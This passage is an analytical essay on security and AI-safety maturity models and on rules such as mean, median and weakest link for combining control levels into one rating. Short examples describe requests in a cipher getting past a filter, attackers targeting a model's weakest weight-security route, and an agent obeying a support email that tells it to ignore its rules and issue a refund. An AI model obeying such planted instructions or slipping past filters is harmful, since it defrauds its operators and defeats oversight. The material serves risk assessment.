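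Maturity levels are least reliable when a control stops working even though staff run it well. For example, a Level 4 filter might have a miss rate of 3% in its monthly tests. The day after a test, the company installs a more capable chatbot that understands requests written in a simple cipher, which the old one answered with nonsense. The filter has never been able to read the cipher and still lets all such requests through, but now users get real answers.

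Nobody has changed the filter or the way staff run it. An assessor who visits that week will find a year of good records and confirm Level 4. The staff won't notice the problem for a month, or longer if their tests contain no ciphers. The 3% depended on both the filter and what the chatbot could understand. Telukunta and colleagues argue that approving conventional automation software amounts to approving its behaviour, but that an AI agent can act in ways that no set of tests lists.

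A company can reduce the risk of relying on outdated effectiveness results by recording the date and model version for each one and treating it as expired when the model changes. The scale's designer can also make Level 4 require a new test after every model change. The level would then depend on whether staff retest in time, but still not on the results.

### The dispute over process and product

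In 1991 Terry Bollinger and Clement McGowan published a critique of the Software Engineering Institute's capability evaluations of military contractors, arguing that the grading was unfair and used too little information to judge a software organisation. In *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations*, Bollinger and McGowan (2009) recalled that evaluators worked out the maturity level from 85 yes-or-no questions. They called this "an astonishingly sparse data set" for a label that could keep a company from bidding for federal contracts.

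Bollinger's deeper objection was that following a procedure exactly does not make a design good. He argued this in an online discussion, and Kambic (1992) quotes him at length in *Re: SEI Process Maturity Model*. A bakery chain gets consistent bread by making every branch follow the same recipe, so a manager can judge the bread largely by whether the bakers keep to it, but programmers design something new each time. Bollinger also complained that no organisation had reached the top levels when the model's creators described them, so there were no data for judging their promises. Kambic replied that people can study how defects get into a design, just as they can with bread. He conceded that nobody had proved the particular model, but thought its questions sensible and a reasonable place to start.

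Work on AI safety includes both routine tasks and design. Switching on a safety filter in every release is routine, and a maturity level measures it well. Working out how a new model might help a poisoner, and what test would reveal it, is closer to design, because two teams could follow the same written procedure and come up with very different tests.

In *Comments on 'A Critical Look'*, Humphrey and Curtis (1991) answered that the critics had misunderstood the evaluations. The SEI instructed its evaluators not to base contract-award recommendations on maturity grades. That is a fair defence of the SEI, but not of what buyers did. In the thesis *Selecting a Software Capability Evaluation for Weapons Acquisition*, US Army captain Raguindin (1994) reports that under the original method, the officials who chose the contractor received a single calculated level. More recently, people had become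 concerned that some government bodies would not consider a bid from a contractor below a minimum level.

The SEI dropped the score in version 1.5 of the method, published in July 1993. Evaluators instead reported strengths, weaknesses and improvement work for each key process area. According to Raguindin, the single level had lacked the detail officials needed to compare bidders, and industry critics had doubted the statistics behind it. The critics argued that the method split one test into a series of hurdles, each with few questions, so errors built up from one hurdle to the next. If evaluators judged each of four hurdles correctly 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, they would get all four right only 66% of the time.

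Bach (1994), in *The Immaturity of CMM*, attacked the model itself. Bach worked on software processes at Borland, which sold programs to the public, and he believed that companies like Borland, Microsoft and Apple would probably all be at Level 1. The model would not distinguish them from a failed start-up, though they were among the most successful and inventive firms in the industry. A member of a government audit team had told him that IBM scored high, yet IBM had made a mess of a new air traffic control system for the Federal Aviation Administration. Bach thought that skilled people often have good processes that nobody has written down. If managers insist on formal processes, staff may keep up a simplified official version for show and do the real work out of sight. He also coined the term "level envy" for organisations that pursue a higher level instead of better work.

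In *A Mature View of the CMM*, Curtis replied that the model was meant to support talented people, not replace them. A golf instructor cannot improve a swing until the pupil can repeat it, and an organisation cannot improve work that it does differently every time. Brilliant individuals do rescue projects, but the only way to repeat that success is to assign the same person again, and there are not enough such people. On the successful software firms, Curtis pointed out that most of the companies that had advertised in the magazines of 1983 had since disappeared. The survivors shipped late, and their licences disclaimed nearly all responsibility for defects.

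Curtis did not dispute that IBM's air traffic project had gone badly. He pointed to company officials' admission that staff had bypassed many of their standard processes to meet the customer's unrealistic schedule. This explanation is consistent with the theory that good processes lead to good software, but it makes the level less useful to a buyer. The Federal Aviation Administration needed to know whether IBM would follow its processes on this project, under this deadline, and a high rating for the organisation could not show that. Someone buying an AI model from a highly rated developer that is rushing to release it before a competitor has the same problem.

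Neither man had strong evidence about products. Bach chose his examples from firms that had survived. Curtis relied largely on case studies, and remarked that few organisations would volunteer to be the control group in an experiment. An SEI survey, *After the Appraisal* (1995), soon suggested that higher maturity is associated with better product quality. Curtis accepted much of Bach's point about level envy. He had heard executives chant "Level 5 by 1995!" and observed that when everyone involved wants a higher rating, a follow-up assessment becomes an audit with rehearsed answers.

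The critics softened over time. In a 1999 postscript, Bach called the model useful and harmless as a list of issues to think about, though he still rejected it as a philosophy. Bollinger and McGowan came to regard its successor, CMMI, as the best available set of necessary but not sufficient conditions for truly important software. The Level 5 filter that misses 30% of attacks is consistent with their view that these conditions are not sufficient. But Bach's successful firms and the engineer who finds 96% of faults suggest that they may not be necessary, unless the software has to keep working after its best people have left.

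### Defence contractors and NIST's tiers

The US Department of Defense later dropped the maturity requirements from its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which covers contractors that handle the department's information. Under the first version, from 2020, a contractor had to carry out the security practices for one of five levels and also show how firmly it had established them, for example through written policies. In November 2021 the department announced a second version with three levels and no maturity processes.

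The department wanted to cut costs, especially for small firms, and to align its requirements with existing federal standards, so the change is not evidence that mature processes fail to protect information. The new levels differ in how many security requirements a contractor must meet and in who checks them (the contractor, an outside assessor or the government). A CMMC level therefore now reflects requirements and evidence more than maturity.

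NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide, sorts organisations into four tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive", by how rigorously they manage cyber risk. The tiers closely resemble maturity levels, but version 1.1 (2018) states that they are not. NIST meant them to help an organisation decide how much rigour it needs. It told organisations to judge their success by whether they had achieved the security outcomes they had chosen, and to move up a tier only where this would reduce risk at an acceptable cost. A firm can therefore choose to stay at the second tier, whereas people tend to see the second of five maturity levels as unfinished work.

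### Conformity and maturity in CEDAR-42001

Organisations can now also obtain certificates for how they manage AI. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what an AI management system must include, such as risk assessments and internal audits. An auditor decides whether an organisation conforms to each requirement, not how maturely it carries out the practice. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) describes a method for assessing both conformity and maturity from the same audit records, designed for AI that controls physical machines, such as robots and self-driving cars.

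The researchers, from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, broke the standard down into 159 questions. For each question, an assessor records the evidence and judges how far the organisation meets the requirement and how serious a failure would be. Twenty-six rules, ranked by priority, turn these judgements into one of four findings: conformity, opportunity for improvement, minor nonconformity or major nonconformity. Items with insufficient evidence count as "not assessed".

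The assessor also scores the practice from 0 to 4 in five dimensions. Traceability measures whether records link decisions and responsibilities to the requirement. Operationalization measures whether staff do what the documents describe, and monitoring measures whether anyone watches how well the practice works. Improvement measures whether known faults lead to changes. Cross-layer integration measures whether the people responsible for different parts of the system, from sensors to human supervisors, coordinate the practice.

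A set of 17 rules then assigns a practice one of five levels, from "initial" to "optimized". The fourth level requires sufficient scores for monitoring and improvement, and the fifth level also requires cross-layer integration. An unresolved nonconformity limits a practice's level regardless of its scores. The method identifies what keeps each practice from reaching a higher level, so two practices at the same level can get different advice. It also sets a higher target level where a failure could do more harm, and assigns each finding either to governance or to one of seven layers of the machine and its supervision.

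Surve and colleagues tried this out on Meridian Robotics, an invented company that runs a fleet of mobile robots. They wrote its policies, registers and meeting records, and gave it strengths and weaknesses. Meridian has an independent emergency-stop system and has validated its robots' stopping distances. But nobody monitors how well its AI models perform in service, and it has not defined how people should oversee the robots or take over by remote control. Its management system also leaves out the communication network, even though that network carries stop commands.

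Of the 159 items, 143 (89.9%) conformed, eight were minor nonconformities, seven were major nonconformities and one was an opportunity for improvement. The researchers then sorted the conforming items by the average of their scores for monitoring, improvement and cross-layer integration, and called an average of at least 2.5 "high assurance". Only 49 of the 143 reached that threshold. Because the researchers had chosen this definition themselves, they also tried four others.

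| Definition of high assurance | Items out of 143 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three scores at least 2.5 (original) | 49 | 34.3% |
| Average of the three at least 2.25 | 63 | 44.1% |
| Average of the three at least 2.75 | 32 | 22.4% |
| Average of the three at least 2.5, and no dimension below 2 | 43 | 30.1% |
| Average of all five scores at least 2.5 | 66 | 46.2% |

If assessors give whole-number scores, the first three definitions amount to requiring 8, 7 or 9 points out of 12. Lowering the requirement from 8 to 7 adds 14 items, and raising it to 9 removes 17. The share depends heavily on where the researchers set the threshold, although most conforming items fall below it in every case. The fourth definition removes six items that met the average requirement despite a score below 2.

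The gap comes mainly from what happens after a practice is in place. Across the company, traceability averaged 2.78 and operationalization 2.72, but monitoring averaged only 1.86 and cross-layer integration 1.65. For sensing and perception, the part of the system that lets a robot notice a person in its way, monitoring averaged 0.8. The 89.9% alone does not show these low scores.

The Meridian figures show that the method can distinguish conformity from maturity, but not how often the two differ in real companies, because the researchers wrote the evidence themselves. A "high assurance" rating also doesn't mean that a control works. A low score means that the records contain little sign of monitoring, improvement or coordination, but the robots' brakes might still be excellent. Surve and colleagues expressly leave technical matters, such as software vulnerabilities and the controller's behaviour,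 to separate tests.

They also applied the method to a real accident. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi stopped, but then made a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Using public documents, the researchers could answer 51 of their 159 questions. They found 50 nonconformities and one conformity, and marked the other 108 questions as not assessed.

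The nonconformities fell mainly into four groups. The car lost track of the pedestrian's position, and its control software moved the car when it should have kept it still. The remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre ended. Cruise's managers communicated and reported the incident poorly. The harm occurred in a fifth area, the car's physical movement, where the researchers saw no main weakness. An organisation that graded only its brakes and steering could have given them a high level and missed these failures.

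The extra detail led the method to recommend different remedies for two Cruise items that were both major nonconformities at the lowest maturity level. The immediate obstacle was a lack of monitoring for the item on disclosure and a lack of improvement for the item on the car's behaviour after a collision.

A tally of 50 failures to one success doesn't describe Cruise as a whole, because accident reports seldom mention what a company did well. Surve and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same public documents to score the items and to interpret the result. Some agreement between the method's findings and the known causes was therefore to be expected, which makes it weaker support for the method. They do not claim that the method would have predicted the accident.

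The software always produces the same level from the same scores, but different assessors might enter different scores, and the researchers did not test how far they would agree. One analyst wrote all 159 questions, and someone else could have divided up the standard differently. The researchers want future studies to use several assessors and real companies, and to compare the results with independent technical tests, which could show whether machines are safer where the records earn high scores.

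## Rules for combining many levels into one rating

The same set of levels can produce very different overall ratings, depending on the rule used to combine them. Suppose an AI developer has eight safety controls, and an assessor has graded each on the five-level federal scale.

| Control | Level |
|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | 4 |
| Misuse filter | 4 |
| Security of the model's weights | 3 |
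| Approval of releases | 4 |
| Monitoring for misuse | 3 |
| Incident response | 2 |
| Staff training | 4 |
| Inventory of models in use | 5 |

Incident response is at Level 2 because the company has a written procedure for emergencies, such as a user getting the model to help plan an attack, but staff do not follow it consistently. The day team knows whom to call and how to cut off access, but the weekend team has never practised the procedure.

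### The formulas

In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the levels of the n controls, w₁ to wₙ are the weights the designer gives them, and "min" means the smallest of the values in brackets.

| Rule | Formula | Result for the eight controls |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level (weakest-link rule) | min(x₁, …, xₙ) | 2 |
| Mean | (x₁ + … + xₙ) ÷ n | 29 ÷ 8 = 3.6 |
| Weighted mean | (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ) | 31 ÷ 9 = 3.4, if incident response counts double |
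| Median | The middle level in order of size, or the mean of the middle two | 4 |
| Most frequent level (mode) | The level that occurs most often | 4 |
| Capped average | min(mean, lowest level + c) | min(3.6, 2 + 1) = 3, if c is 1 |
| Score limited by gates | min(score, ceiling of each gate the company fails) | 2 or 3.6, depending on the gates |

A weighted mean counts important controls more heavily, but one low level still has limited influence. Incident response would need six times the weight of each of the other controls to bring this company's score down to 3.0, and 19 times to bring it down to 2.5.

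In the capped average, c is the number of levels by which the average may exceed the lowest level. If c is 0, the result is the same as under the weakest-link rule. If c is 2, the cap is 4 and has no effect on this company's average of 3.6.

A gate sets a minimum level for a particular control and caps the organisation's overall rating if that control falls short. Suppose no company can rate above Level 2 unless its misuse filter, weight security and incident response are all at Level 3 or higher. The company's incident response is below Level 3, so its score drops from 3.6 to 2. If the gates had covered only the filter and weight security, the company would have kept its 3.6. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which controls are critical. The staged Capability Maturity Model consisted entirely of gates, and AgentStripes, the maturity model for AI agents, also uses them.

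The mean, the weighted mean and the capped average all assume equal steps between levels. The most frequent level does not, and the median does so only when it falls between two levels.

### What each rating suggests to a reader

If the overall rating is the median or the most frequent level, a customer who sees only "Level 4" would expect the company to measure how well its controls work and fix the problems it finds. The company does this for five of the eight controls. The customer might well assume that the company has timed how quickly it can cut off a dangerous user, but half its staff have never tried. The median and the most frequent level would both still be 4 if all three controls now below Level 4 fell to Level 1.

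A mean of 3.6 suggests that all of a company's controls are at Level 3 or 4. Another company with five controls at Level 4 and three at Level 3 would have the same mean, so the mean alone can't distinguish the two. Each one-level drop in incident response lowers the mean by only an eighth of a level, and the company could offset a one-level drop by raising staff training from Level 4 to Level 5.

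A reader would conclude from the capped rating of 3 that staff consistently follow all the procedures, which is true of every control except incident response. A reader who knows that the cap is one level above the lowest control can also tell that no control is below Level 2. If the company also publishes its uncapped average of 3.6, that reader can tell that the cap applied and that at least one control is at Level 2.

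The weakest-link rating of 2 means that every control is at least at Level 2. But it also suggests that the company is generally bad at following its own procedures. The company gets the same rating as one with all eight controls at Level 2, even though its tests and filter are well run.

The next table shows how the ratings respond if only incident response changes.

| Rule | Incident response at 1 | At 2 (now) | At 3 |
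|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Most frequent level | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Capped average (lowest plus one) | 2 | 3 | 3.8 |

If the weekend team has the lowest level, a manager can raise the overall rating under the weakest-link rule only by training that team. If the manager's bonus depends on the median level instead, the bonus gives them no reason to do so.

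### Rounding and grouping

A mean of 3.6 becomes Level 4 if the assessor rounds to the nearest whole number, but Level 3 if the assessor rounds down. A scheme that publishes whole levels therefore needs a stated rounding rule.

Grouping controls can also change their average, though it doesn't change the lowest level. Suppose the designer sorts the eight controls into three groups and averages each group first. Tests, release approval, training and the inventory average 4.25. The filter, weight security and monitoring average 3.33. Incident response, alone in its group, has a 2. The mean of the three groups is 3.2 instead of 3.6, because incident response now counts for a third of the score instead of an eighth. The designer may have grouped the controls only to make the report easier to read.

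### Federal security ratings since 2017

The US government has changed how inspectors general combine levels but kept the five levels. According to CIGIE's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024), inspectors used to answer mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agency had given its staff security training. A 2014 law then required them to judge whether security was effective as well as whether agencies complied with the rules. They began using the five levels for one area in 2015 and for all areas in 2017.

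Inspectors combine the levels for individual questions into a level for each domain, such as security training. They then combine the domain levels into a level for each broader function, such as Protect, and the function levels into a rating for the whole programme.

CIGIE's *FY 2017 Inspector General FISMA Metrics* (2017) made the most frequent level the rating for each domain. In its example, an agency with three answers at Level 2 and four at Level 4 is rated Level 4. Averaging the answers would give 3.1, and taking the lowest would give 2. If two levels tied, the agency got the higher one. CIGIE encouraged inspectors to use the same rule for functions and for the whole programme, but let them choose a different level, or call a programme effective even if it was below Level 4, so that they could consider each agency's mission, resources and challenges. It gave no reason for preferring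 the most frequent level to an average.

In 2021, CISA noted that this method gave every question equal weight, and proposed a weighted average that would count ten priority questions double. The ten reflected the administration's priorities, the most valuable controls and the questions on which agencies had scored worst. In CISA's example, four of ten risk management questions are answered at Level 4, four at Level 3 and two at Level 2. The existing rule would have resolved the tie between 3 and 4 as a 4. The proposed rule doubled the weight of two answers, a 2 and a 3, giving 37 ÷ 12 = 3.08, or Level 3. An unweighted mean would have been 3.2, also Level 3, so in this case the switch to averaging mattered more than the weights.

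The following year, Congress's audit office, GAO, found in *Cybersecurity* (2022) that inspectors were applying the guidance on overall ratings inconsistently because it was not always clear. GAO wanted the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to specify when inspectors should use the recommended method and when to use another. It also wanted a more precise rating than "effective" or "not effective", which did not clearly show how far agencies had progressed. OMB initially rejected both recommendations, partly to preserve inspectors' flexibility. It later accepted the first, and GAO considers the 2025 guidance to have met it. As of August 2026, OMB had no plans to act on the second.

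#### The switch to an average in 2023

CISA's *FY 2023-2024 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2023) replaced the most frequent level with an unweighted average, and gave two reasons. First, OMB and CIGIE had analysed the weighting pilot and the ratings from 2020 to 2022, and found that an unweighted average came closer than the most frequent level to the ratings inspectors had given. Second, inspectors had begun in 2022 to answer a smaller set of core questions every year, which left few questions in some domains. The most frequent level is unreliable when there are few answers. If a domain has only two answers, a 3 and a 4, they tie and the agency gets a 4.

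The second reason is sound. The first shows only that the average matched the inspectors' judgement more closely. To show that it was also a better guide to security, OMB and CIGIE would have had to compare the ratings with something independent, such as how often attackers got into each agency's systems. CISA also repeated the objection that the old rule weighted all questions equally, although an unweighted average does the same within a domain.

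The new rule left inspectors considerable discretion. CISA told them to average the core questions separately from the supplemental ones, to focus on the core results, and to consider evidence such as penetration tests and real security incidents. CISA also stopped automatic rounding. If two functions are at Level 3 and three are at Level 4, the average is 3.60. The 2021 proposal would have rounded that to Level 4, while the 2023 rules leave it at 3.60 for the inspector to interpret. In one of CISA's hypothetical examples, the Identify function and the whole programme both have a core average of 3.6, but the inspector judges the function effective and the programme not effective, because the programme's detection and recovery are weak.

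CIGIE reports that inspectors judged about 60% of agencies effective throughout 2020 to 2023, so the new rule made little visible difference to their judgments. The questions also changed, however, so this comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect. Inspectors could override the calculated rating under both rules. CIGIE suggests, for example, that a small agency with simple systems may decide a higher level isn't worth the cost, while a large intelligence agency may accept nothing below Level 5.

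#### The weighted pilot of 2025

In 2025, OMB and CIGIE piloted another weighted average. Software calculated it in the background while inspectors kept using the unweighted average. According to CISA, the pilot was a response to feedback from a working group of federal chief information officers. Some questions matter more than others, and some activities depend on others. For example, an agency has to know what equipment it owns before it can monitor that equipment effectively.

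The pilot singled out eight "foundational" questions. Three cover governance, four cover inventories of systems, hardware, software and data, and one covers analyses of how a disruption would affect the agency's work. The formula is:

(2 × foundational maturity + remaining core maturity) ÷ 3

If each term is the average of its group, the eight foundational questions share two thirds of the score and the 16 remaining core questions share one third. Each foundational question therefore has four times the weight of each remaining core question, rather than twice.

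Extra weight is still a weak way to represent dependence. An agency with no established procedures for any of its four inventories would get a 1 for each. If it got a 5 for everything else, its foundational average would be 3, its other average would be 5, and its score would be 3.7. If good monitoring requires good inventories, the high marks for monitoring are doubtful, and a gate on the inventories would reflect that better than extra weight.

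### The Gulf Coast Council in 2026

The unweighted average was still in use in August 2026, when the US Treasury's inspector general published *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026). Congress created the council in 2012 to help restore the region after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The accounting firm RMA Associates evaluated the council's information security from April 2025 to March 2026 for the inspector general.

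RMA rated four of the 25 answers at Level 5, 17 at Level 4 and four at Level 3. It averaged the ratings in each function and rounded each average down to a whole number.

| Function | Average | Level RMA reported | Lowest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Identify | 3.67 | 3 | 3 |
| Protect | 4.13 | 4 | 4 |
| Detect | 4.33 | 4 | 4 |
| Respond | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Recover | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |

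In all six functions, the reported level happens to equal the lowest answer. The weakest-link rule would therefore have produced the same function levels, but it would have rated the whole programme 3, whereas RMA rated it 4 and judged it effective.

The overall level depended on judgement as well as arithmetic. The mean of all 25 answers is exactly 4.0, but if one more answer had been a level lower, the mean would have been 3.96, which becomes Level 3 when the decimals are dropped. The mean of the six function averages is 3.94, which also becomes Level 3. Treasury OIG gives an overall average of 3.82 for the core questions, on which RMA said it had focused. RMA acknowledged using its judgement, citing the chief information officer's close involvement, the council's simple technology and tests that had found no exceptions (cases in which a control failed to work as intended).

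Most other rules would have supported the 4. The median, the most frequent answer, and an average capped at one level above the lowest are all 4. The 2025 pilot formula gives 4.04. Only the weakest-link rule and some ways of averaging and rounding produce a 3.

The council's systems are very small. Its office network has no servers, only laptops that connect to the internet through a leased wireless access point. Outside providers run its other systems, and it does not process personal information itself. RMA took the council's size into account in several individual answers and in the overall judgement.

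Two of the four answers at Level 3 are also little evidence of weakness. The council had no security incidents during the year, so RMA could not check whether it would measure the impact of one and quickly fix the same flaw elsewhere. RMA also thought such a simple, low-risk system did not need automated tests of its contingency plans. The other two answers reflect more ordinary gaps. The council had not made sure that its monitoring processes covered its data inventories, and it used its automated overview of risks consistently but had not earned a higher level for it.

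The evaluation's most important warning concerns the chief information officer, who alone oversees all of the council's technology. RMA suggested considering whether one person was enough for timely incident response and for keeping operations going, but it did not lower any answer for this reason. A reader who saw only a rating of 3 or 4 would therefore not have known about the concern.

### The SANS self-assessment for AI

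The SANS Institute combines a weighted mean with caps in its 2026 self-assessment for AI security. Respondents answer five questions for each of three pillars: Protect (securing AI systems), Utilize (using AI for security work) and Govern (policy, risk and oversight). The tool calculates a weighted score, converts it to one of five stages and then applies two limits:

- The Governance Floor Rule limits the overall stage to one above the Govern stage.
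- The Minimum Pillar Rule limits it to one above the score of the lowest pillar.

The weights depend on the respondent's industry. By default, Protect and Govern count for 35% each and Utilize for 30%, but the SANS Institute raises Govern to 40% for government and defence, and to 45% for education and research. With the default weights, a company that scores 5 for Protect, 4 for Utilize and 1 for Govern has a weighted score of 3.3. The limits then lower the company's rating from Stage 3 to Stage 2.

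The SANS Institute introduced the limits so that a strong pillar could not hide a critical weakness in another. It argues that a company with excellent AI-powered threat detection but no governance is "structurally exposed". Without governance, staff experiment with AI unchecked, and the people responsible for securing it have no policy to back them up.

The Governance Floor Rule never changes a result by itself, because the Minimum Pillar Rule already sets the same limit when Govern is the lowest pillar and a stricter one when another pillar is lower. The governance rule is still useful for explaining to a company with weak governance why its stage is low.

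The Minimum Pillar Rule treats a low score for Utilize as severely as a low score for Protect or Govern. A company that scores 5 for Protect and Govern but 1 for Utilize, because it makes almost no use of AI in its own security work, has a weighted score of 3.8. The rule still limits it to Stage 2, the same as the company with almost no governance. The SANS Institute gives Utilize less weight in most industries because failures in the other two pillars create risks that strength in Utilize cannot offset. Applying the limit only to low scores for Protect and Govern would fit that reasoning better.

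Both limits also apply to pillar scores, not individual controls. If the tool averages the five answers in a pillar, a company with four 5s and a 1 would score 4.2 for that pillar, and the 1 would not trigger either limit. Averaging could hide the eight-control company's poor incident response in the same way.

The evidence rule allows no more than a 2 for any answer a company cannot document, and it applies before the answers are combined. A company without any documents therefore cannot get beyond Stage 2 overall. If it lacks documents for only some answers, the effect depends on which pillars those answers are in. Suppose a company can document ten answers at Level 4 but has to limit the other five to Level 2. If the tool averages answers and all five are in one pillar, that pillar scores 2 and the overall stage cannot exceed 3. If the five are spread across the pillars, no pillar scores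 below 2.8, and the overall limit is either higher than 3 or has no effect.

Respondents apply the evidence rule to themselves, so someone who wants a better result can ignore it. The results page shows the weighted score, the stage before the limits are applied, and the final stage. A customer who asks a supplier for the full page and the documents behind a few of the higher answers will learn much more than from the final stage alone.

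## The argument for taking the lowest level

The developer with eight graded controls averages 3.6 but gets a 2 under the weakest-link rule, because its weekend team has never practised the emergency procedure. There are four arguments for using the lowest level, based on probability, attackers' behaviour, the properties of ordinal scales and managers' incentives. Each depends on a premise that holds for only some sets of controls.

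### When every control has to hold

Sometimes a developer can prevent a harm only if several controls all work. Suppose a new model could help a novice make a pathogen. Testers have to discover this, managers who approve releases have to act on it, and engineers have to add a safeguard to every product. If any of them fails, the public can get the dangerous help.

The chance that all the controls work can be no higher than the chance that the least reliable one works. If the engineers add the safeguard only 80% of the time, better testing can't raise the overall chance above 80%. If p₁ to pₙ are the chances that each of n controls works, then:

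P(all n controls work) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

However the failures are related, the chance that all the controls work can't exceed the chance that the least reliable one works, but it may be much lower. Suppose eight controls each work 95% of the time. If they fail independently, all eight work 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of the time. If they always fail together, perhaps because one overstretched team runs them all, the figure is 95%. If no two ever fail together, one of them fails 8 × 5% = 40% of the time, so all eight work only 60% of the time. Without knowing how the failures are related, we can say only that the figure is between 60% and 95%, and the lowest individual value gives the top of that range.

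The lowest level sets an upper limit on how safe a developer can be, but it can be a poor estimate of how safe the developer is. It can even rank the less safe of two developers higher.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the eight controls | All 90% | One 80%, seven 99% |
| Lowest value | 90% | 80% |
| Chance that all eight work, if failures are independent | 43% | 75% |
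| Possible range, if the dependence is unknown | 20% to 90% | 73% to 80% |

Developer A's lowest level is higher than Developer B's, but eight moderate weaknesses can add up to more risk than a single larger one. A customer who needed all eight controls to work would probably prefer Developer B.

Extending the ceiling from probabilities to maturity levels is the shakiest part of the argument. It works only if a higher level always means a more reliable control and the same level means the same reliability for every control, and neither is guaranteed. A company might have both the Level 5 filter that misses 30% of skilled attacks and the Level 1 engineer who finds 96% of planted faults. The engineer's check has the lowest level, but the filter is less reliable, so someone who used the overall rating of 1 to find the company's weak spot would look in the wrong place.

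### When an attacker can choose where to strike

A thief who knows which route to a model's weights is least protected can take it, however strong the developer's defences are on average. Suppose there are eight routes. The controls stop 95% of attempts on seven of them, but only 60% on the eighth, which runs through an old backup server. A thief who picks a route at random succeeds 9.4% of the time, while one who knows about the backup server succeeds 40% of the time. If the developer then improves the seven good controls to 99%, the random thief's chance falls to 5.9%, but the informed thief's chance is still 40%.

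The informed thief's chance of success is 1 − min(p₁, …, pₙ), so the lowest value is now the exact chance of stopping the thief rather than an upper limit. This assumes that the thief knows which route is weakest, every route leads to the same prize, and the thief gets only one attempt. If the controls fail independently, a thief who could try all eight routes unnoticed would succeed 58% of the time, so even the lowest value overstates the protection against a persistent attacker.

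Attackers also differ in how closely they study their targets. The *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, describes the least skilled as trying common tricks on many targets to find any victim, while the most skilled study one target's controls and work out how to get round them. An organisation with an unusual weak point might escape the least skilled attackers for years, but it should expect the most skilled to find it.

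Many harms from AI involve an adversary. Users try to talk chatbots into giving weapons advice, and criminals plant instructions in the emails and web pages that AI agents read. Naik and colleagues illustrate their model of agent maturity with example failures. In one, a support email tells an agent to ignore its rules and refund an order in full, and the agent does so. Other examples involve no adversary. A customer asks an agent to cancel the last order, and it cancels every order on the account. An agent with no retry limit gets an error from a tool and keeps retrying all night, making tens of thousands of calls to the model.

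With accidents like these, the total harm depends on how often each control could fail and how bad each failure is. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 orders and 100 calendar invitations a week and makes a mistake in every one. The check on orders misses 1% of the mistakes and the check on invitations misses 10%, so 100 wrong orders and ten wrong invitations get through. Halving the miss rate for invitations, the weakest link, would prevent five mistakes a week, while halving it for orders would prevent 50.

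Some cases fall between a deliberate attack and an accident. An agent that tries many ways to finish a task may find the one route its developer left unguarded, even though nobody meant any harm. The more routes it tries, the better the attacker model fits the risk.

Naik and colleagues apply the same strict limit to safeguards against attacks and against accidents. If any of six safeguards falls below "adequate", the agent can earn no more than one of the seven "stripes" on their scale. They reason that strength elsewhere does not offset the harm. For example, excellent protection against planted instructions does not stop an agent from getting stuck in an endless loop. This is a good reason to stop one safeguard from compensating for another, but it applies only where a failure could do serious harm. Naik and colleagues accordingly set minimum requirements for just nine of their 40 capabilities,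 while the other 31 only contribute to a score.

### When the levels give only an order

The average of a set of maturity levels depends on the numbers assigned to the levels. If one company has three controls at levels 3, 3 and 3, and another has three at levels 1, 4 and 5, the second company has the higher average, about 3.3 to 3. But if the same five levels are numbered 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the first company has the higher average, 8 to about 6.7. This numbering might suit someone who thinks that the early steps, from improvised work to consistent practice, remove most of the risk.

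| Rule | Numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Numbered 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | Company ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 and 3.3 | 8 and 6.7 | Changes from the second to the first |
| Lowest level | 3 and 1 | 8 and 1 | The first both times |
| Median | 3 and 4 | 8 and 9 | The second both times |

The companies haven't changed, but the average reverses their order. The lowest level keeps it.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the principle behind this objection in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). The levels of an ordinal scale can be renumbered in any way that preserves their order, so a statistic is appropriate only if it keeps its meaning after renumbering. By this rule, researchers can use the median but, strictly speaking, not the mean. Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data often gave useful results anyway.

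The median passes too, and it ranks the two companies in the opposite order to the lowest level. The ordinal argument is therefore a reason not to average, but it doesn't single out the weakest-link rule. *On Order Invariant Synthesizing Functions* (2002), by the mathematician Jean-Luc Marichal, identifies which rules pass. It considers continuous rules, which don't jump when an input changes slightly, and requires a rule to return 3 when every input is 3. For its comparisons to stay the same under every renumbering, such a rule can use only two operations, taking the lower of two values and taking the higher.

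If the rule must also treat all controls alike, the only options are the lowest level, the second-lowest, and so on up to the highest. The eight-control company's levels, in order, are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The ordering alone gives no reason to prefer the lowest level, 2, over the second-lowest, 3, as the overall rating. A designer who wants the 2 needs another reason, such as that an attacker will find the weekend team. If the rule may treat controls differently, it can also take the higher level of two layered controls before comparing the result with the rest.

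The objection to averages matters only when each company is ahead of the other on some control. If one company is at least as high on every control and higher on at least one, its average is higher under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. The lowest level can miss such a difference, since companies at (2, 2, 2) and (2, 5, 5) both get a 2. A scheme could break the tie by comparing the second-lowest levels, which also uses only the order of the levels.

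#### The same level for different controls

Taking the lowest level also assumes that Level 3 means the same for every control. Suppose one company has a misuse filter at Level 4 and staff training at Level 2, and another has both at Level 3. The second company has the higher overall rating, 3 against 2. Now suppose the designer had written easier requirements for training, so that the same training programmes earned Level 4 at the first company and Level 5 at the second. The first company would then have the higher rating, 4 against 3, although neither company had changed its controls.

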